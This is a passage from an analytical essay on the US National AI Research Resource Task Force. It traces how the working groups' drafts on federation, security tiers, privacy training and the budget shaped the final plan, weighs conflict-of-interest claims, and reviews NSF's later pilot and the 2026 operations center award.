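Every member at the time except Parker belonged to one of these three. The other five groups included ones on governance, computing and data, but no list of their members appears to be available online. This gap is serious because the governance and computing groups dealt with the questions in which the members' employers had the most at stake. The comparison can show that a group's idea survived, but not who in the group thought of it.

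### Technical integration

Half the members of the technical integration group had run supercomputing centers, and the group assumed from the start that the NAIRR would join the country's existing research computing. Its main finding was that linking separately owned computers was a mature technology. The group named two networks to copy: XSEDE, an NSF program that gave researchers access to academic supercomputers, and the Open Science Grid, which pools computing from many institutions. Linking data collections, AI test facilities and devices in the field was less mature, and the group thought it would need special attention.

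The group therefore recommended a federated design, in which many institutions own the computers and data and users reach them all through one portal. The NAIRR Task Force adopted this design and some of the group's wording. The group wanted users to pick an application, a computer and a dataset from a list, then run their work through a portal with "a uniform, integrated view", a phrase that also appears in the Task Force's final report. The members also kept the group's advice to renew the equipment often and the option of paying an outside firm to build the portal. The group had proposed allocating computing in dollars, but the members settled on credits whose rates would follow the cost of computing time or storage.

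All this reflects the experience of Norman's group, but the group probably did not originate the federated approach. It more likely worked out how to federate the NAIRR than decided whether to. Gianchandani had told Tech Brew that combining existing resources was a priority, and according to the National Science Foundation, an earlier group had also discussed computing by the second meeting.

### Security and access

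The security group's draft combined its members' expertise in standards, confidential government data and commercial cloud services. It started from FedRAMP, a federal program that sets common security rules for cloud services. The group wanted the NAIRR to use FedRAMP's standards at first, without the full approval process, and to replace them with its own over two years. It warned that full approval could be too difficult for some resource providers to obtain.

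The group also proposed tiered access, with a "green zone" open to everyone and secure enclaves (closed computing environments for highly sensitive data) open only to some users. The members embraced this approach at the February meeting, according to the White House's *Readout of the Fifth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022). In the final report, the tiers became two zones, NAIRR-Open and NAIRR-Secure, each with its own uniform rules.

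The final report drops the two-year transition. It cites FedRAMP only as one example of a suitable set of controls and relies on NIST guidelines and the "Five Safes", a framework that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The members also addressed formal approval to operate, a question the group had left open. If a dataset's owner required this approval, the provider running the secure zone would have to obtain it.

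The draft is mild evidence against the idea that Moore used the group to help Google. Requiring full FedRAMP approval would probably have favored large cloud companies over university centers, and the group advised against it.

### Privacy and civil rights

The privacy group relied heavily on people from outside. Its notes from the January 2022 conversation with Crawford, Norris and Yu include recommendations to record where datasets came from, audit those in use and create a way to withdraw bad ones. The final report includes a public index that would flag known problems and withdrawn datasets, and an archive of retired datasets for researchers to study. The notes do not attribute the recommendations to individuals, but this is the clearest case of outside advice reaching the plan through a working group.

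The plan also kept the group's training rule almost unchanged. All users would have to complete training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before getting access, and again every year.

Ethics review changed more. The governance group had proposed an Ethics Review Board, and the privacy group wanted it to help vet proposed projects and their results. In the final report it became an Ethics Advisory Board, which would still evaluate how users applied AI and handle complaints, but as an adviser to the organization running the NAIRR. Its membership improved, however. The governance group's chart appears to have given the review to government stakeholders, while the final report calls for experts in privacy and civil rights and people from advocacy groups.

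Outside speakers may have helped keep the idea of ethics and society review boards under consideration. According to the White House, a panel at the April 2022 meeting suggested such boards, although the proposal was already in the February slides.

### Building, sharing or renting computers

The largest sums depended on where the computing would come from. The table sets out the three options from STPI's February 2022 briefing.

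| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Build new computers for the NAIRR | More control over design and policy; possibly competitive on cost in the long run | Slow to launch; expensive at first; slow to take up new technology; needs a large expert staff |
| Share federally funded computers | Quick to launch; cheaper at first; includes some of the most powerful machines | Slow to take up new technology; may need expanding to serve existing users as well |
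| Buy from commercial clouds | Quick to launch; cheaper at first; quick to take up new technology; gives users experience useful in later jobs | Limited by the types and prices on offer; reinforces reliance on companies; may need detailed negotiation over intellectual property |

The members recommended expanding some existing centers, paying for new systems designed for AI and negotiating discounted contracts with public clouds. At least one machine would have to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The Operating Entity, the organization in charge of daily operations, would not run most of the hardware itself.

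This was a sensible answer to STPI's comparison, since each source is weak roughly where another is strong. A committee that included both center directors and a cloud executive could also accept it easily. The members left the exact balance to later funding competitions, so neither side had to give up anything in the plan.

### The $2.6 billion budget

The Task Force estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years: $2.25 billion for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. A new group of providers, costing $750 million, would start every two years and serve for six.

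The members based these figures on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. They adjusted it for "oversubscription of about 125 percent", meaning researchers had asked for more computing than the agency could supply. On that basis, the agency would have needed just over $1 billion to serve about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. The members then added the costs of data, software and training and allowed for growth in the field.

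This method has two weaknesses. The members assumed that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of advanced computing, but the shortage that led to the NAIRR was worst for people training very large AI models. The number of users was also hard to estimate. STPI counted 404,858 researchers at US institutions who had published at least one AI paper between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 who had published five or more.

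The plan's own figures are also hard to reconcile. At $53 million per thousand users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. The members wanted the finished NAIRR to give 150,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors, or to serve half that number plus up to 120 teams working on models the size of GPT-3. Both estimates can hold only if computing becomes much cheaper or most users need less of it than the agency's users did.

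The rules for awards show the operators' thinking most clearly. The largest award would be $200 million, with $90 million to acquire a system and $110 million to run it. The split is based on an assumed running cost of up to 20 percent of the purchase price per year, or up to $108 million over six years. This suits a supercomputing center that buys a machine and keeps it, but has little to do with renting from a commercial cloud, where the company owns the hardware.

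### Whether the members served their institutions

The plan gave leading roles to NSF and OSTP, the agencies that convened the Task Force and supplied its two co-chairs. A majority of members recommended NSF as the administrative home, which would choose and oversee the Operating Entity. The members listed the qualities they wanted in such an agency, including ties to AI researchers and experience supporting several kinds of AI research, and concluded that NSF had them. The director of OSTP's National AI Initiative Office would chair the steering committee, with co-chairs rotating among other agencies.

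The choice of NSF is easy to defend because NSF already paid for many of the computers and networks the plan would use. The plan also limited what NSF would gain. Congress would give it the money for the Operating Entity and the evaluation, about 15 percent of the total, and divide the $2.25 billion for resources among several agencies, probably including NSF.

Computing centers, the kind of institution that Norman, Stanzione and Streitz came from, also stood to benefit. The members proposed expanding selected existing sites and putting shared data infrastructure at supercomputing centers. They advised modeling the open zone partly on the National Research Platform, a computing network led by Norman's university. These proposals also followed from the decision to federate, and any center could compete for the awards.

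Companies, however, lost a proposed role in overseeing the NAIRR. The governance group's draft called for a board of directors with seats for government agencies, universities and industry, including small companies and "hyperscalers", the largest cloud providers. The interim report still proposed a board. FedScoop's *Task force shares its preliminary vision for a National AI Research Resource* described the plan at that stage as a federated system run by a nongovernmental body. In the final report, the members replaced the board with a steering committee made up only of federal agencies, explaining that two overseers could give the Operating Entity conflicting instructions.

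Companies and universities both lost their seats with real authority and kept only places on advisory boards. This is evidence against the idea that Moore secured power for Google. But the change also strengthened the federal agencies, so the members from government may still have secured power for their own agencies.

The members considered hiring commercial AI marketplaces to find and organize data, which is close to what Braga's company, Defined.ai, sells. They called the marketplace "a powerful concept" but thought that a public data commons, where researchers share and improve datasets, would probably suit a federally funded resource better. They left the Operating Entity free to try either, so if Braga pressed for the commercial option, she only partly succeeded.

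The Task Force also departed from a recommendation by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Li co-directed. In its response to OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), the institute asked the Task Force to limit access to universities at first. The members instead included nonprofits, government agencies and small businesses with certain federal grants among the main users, though academic researchers still had priority when the NAIRR allocated computing. Having a director on the Task Force therefore did not guarantee that an institution's recommendations would be adopted. This is weaker evidence of Li's own influence, because she may not have argued for the institute's position.

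Much of the plan can be explained by factors other than the members' expertise and interests. Congress had already required a portal, access controls, educational tools and an assessment of privacy and civil rights, so including them isn't evidence of the members' influence. The steering committee came from a model that the National Research Council had reviewed in 1999 for large shared physics facilities. STPI's staff framed the choice between building, sharing and renting. The members' influence is easiest to see where the law left a choice and a group's draft closely matches the final text, as with the design of the portal, the tiers of access and the annual training.

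The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. The plan favored federal agencies and computing centers as groups, and people from both helped write it, but no available evidence shows that a member steered a benefit to their own employer.

### What the government has built

The members proposed an optional pilot that would use existing computers while the government set up the full NAIRR. NSF launched one in January 2024, a year after the final report. In 2026, NSF reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 private-sector partners. Universities, agencies and companies supplied resources, so the pilot followed the mixed approach in the plan.

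The Task Force wanted the main portal and a basic set of resources to be available within 21 months of the program's launch. NSF did not invite proposals for an organization to run the NAIRR until September 2025, when it issued *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The call came from the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which Parashar had headed while co-chairing the Task Force. NSF described the planned operations center as an initial step from the pilot to a lasting national program.

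On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award and would run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the award at $35 million over five years. The operations center will coordinate resource providers, build the national portal and support users, which are the main jobs the Task Force had planned for the Operating Entity. The portal will be based on the Texas center's existing software.

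Norman once directed the San Diego center, and Stanzione still directs the one in Texas. Frank Würthwein, who leads the new operations center, briefed the Task Force in August 2021 as interim head of the San Diego center. Neither Norman nor Stanzione is among the operations center's five named leaders, though Stanzione welcomed the award on behalf of the Texas center.

These links deserve notice, but they are weak evidence of self-dealing. NSF chose the two centers through an open call more than two years after the Task Force finished. Both centers had decades of experience with this kind of work, which also made their directors plausible members of the Task Force. The award would be easier to judge if NSF published the number of competing bids and the reviewers' reasons.

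The result is much smaller than the plan. The award provides about $7 million a year, roughly 12 percent of the $60 million that the Task Force wanted for the Operating Entity in a normal year. Other NSF programs will work with the center, including a $100 million program of state and regional computing hubs announced in August 2026. Even with these programs, the known funding is far below the $375 million a year planned for resource providers.

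Increasing the diversity of AI researchers was one of the Task Force's four goals, but it is not among the goals that Bruch lists for the NAIRR in 2026. Those are faster discovery, a larger trained workforce, wider use of public and private resources, and progress on the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI. Ethics review, which the privacy group had backed, is also missing from the center's published duties.

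The NAIRR also may not have gained the legal basis its planners wanted. The Task Force attached to its final report a draft bill that would have authorized $440 million a year through 2028. Members of Congress introduced their own bill to establish the NAIRR, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 and again in 2025. NSF and the San Diego center did not mention any such law when they announced the operations center, which suggests that Congress had still not passed one.

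The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but by September it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).
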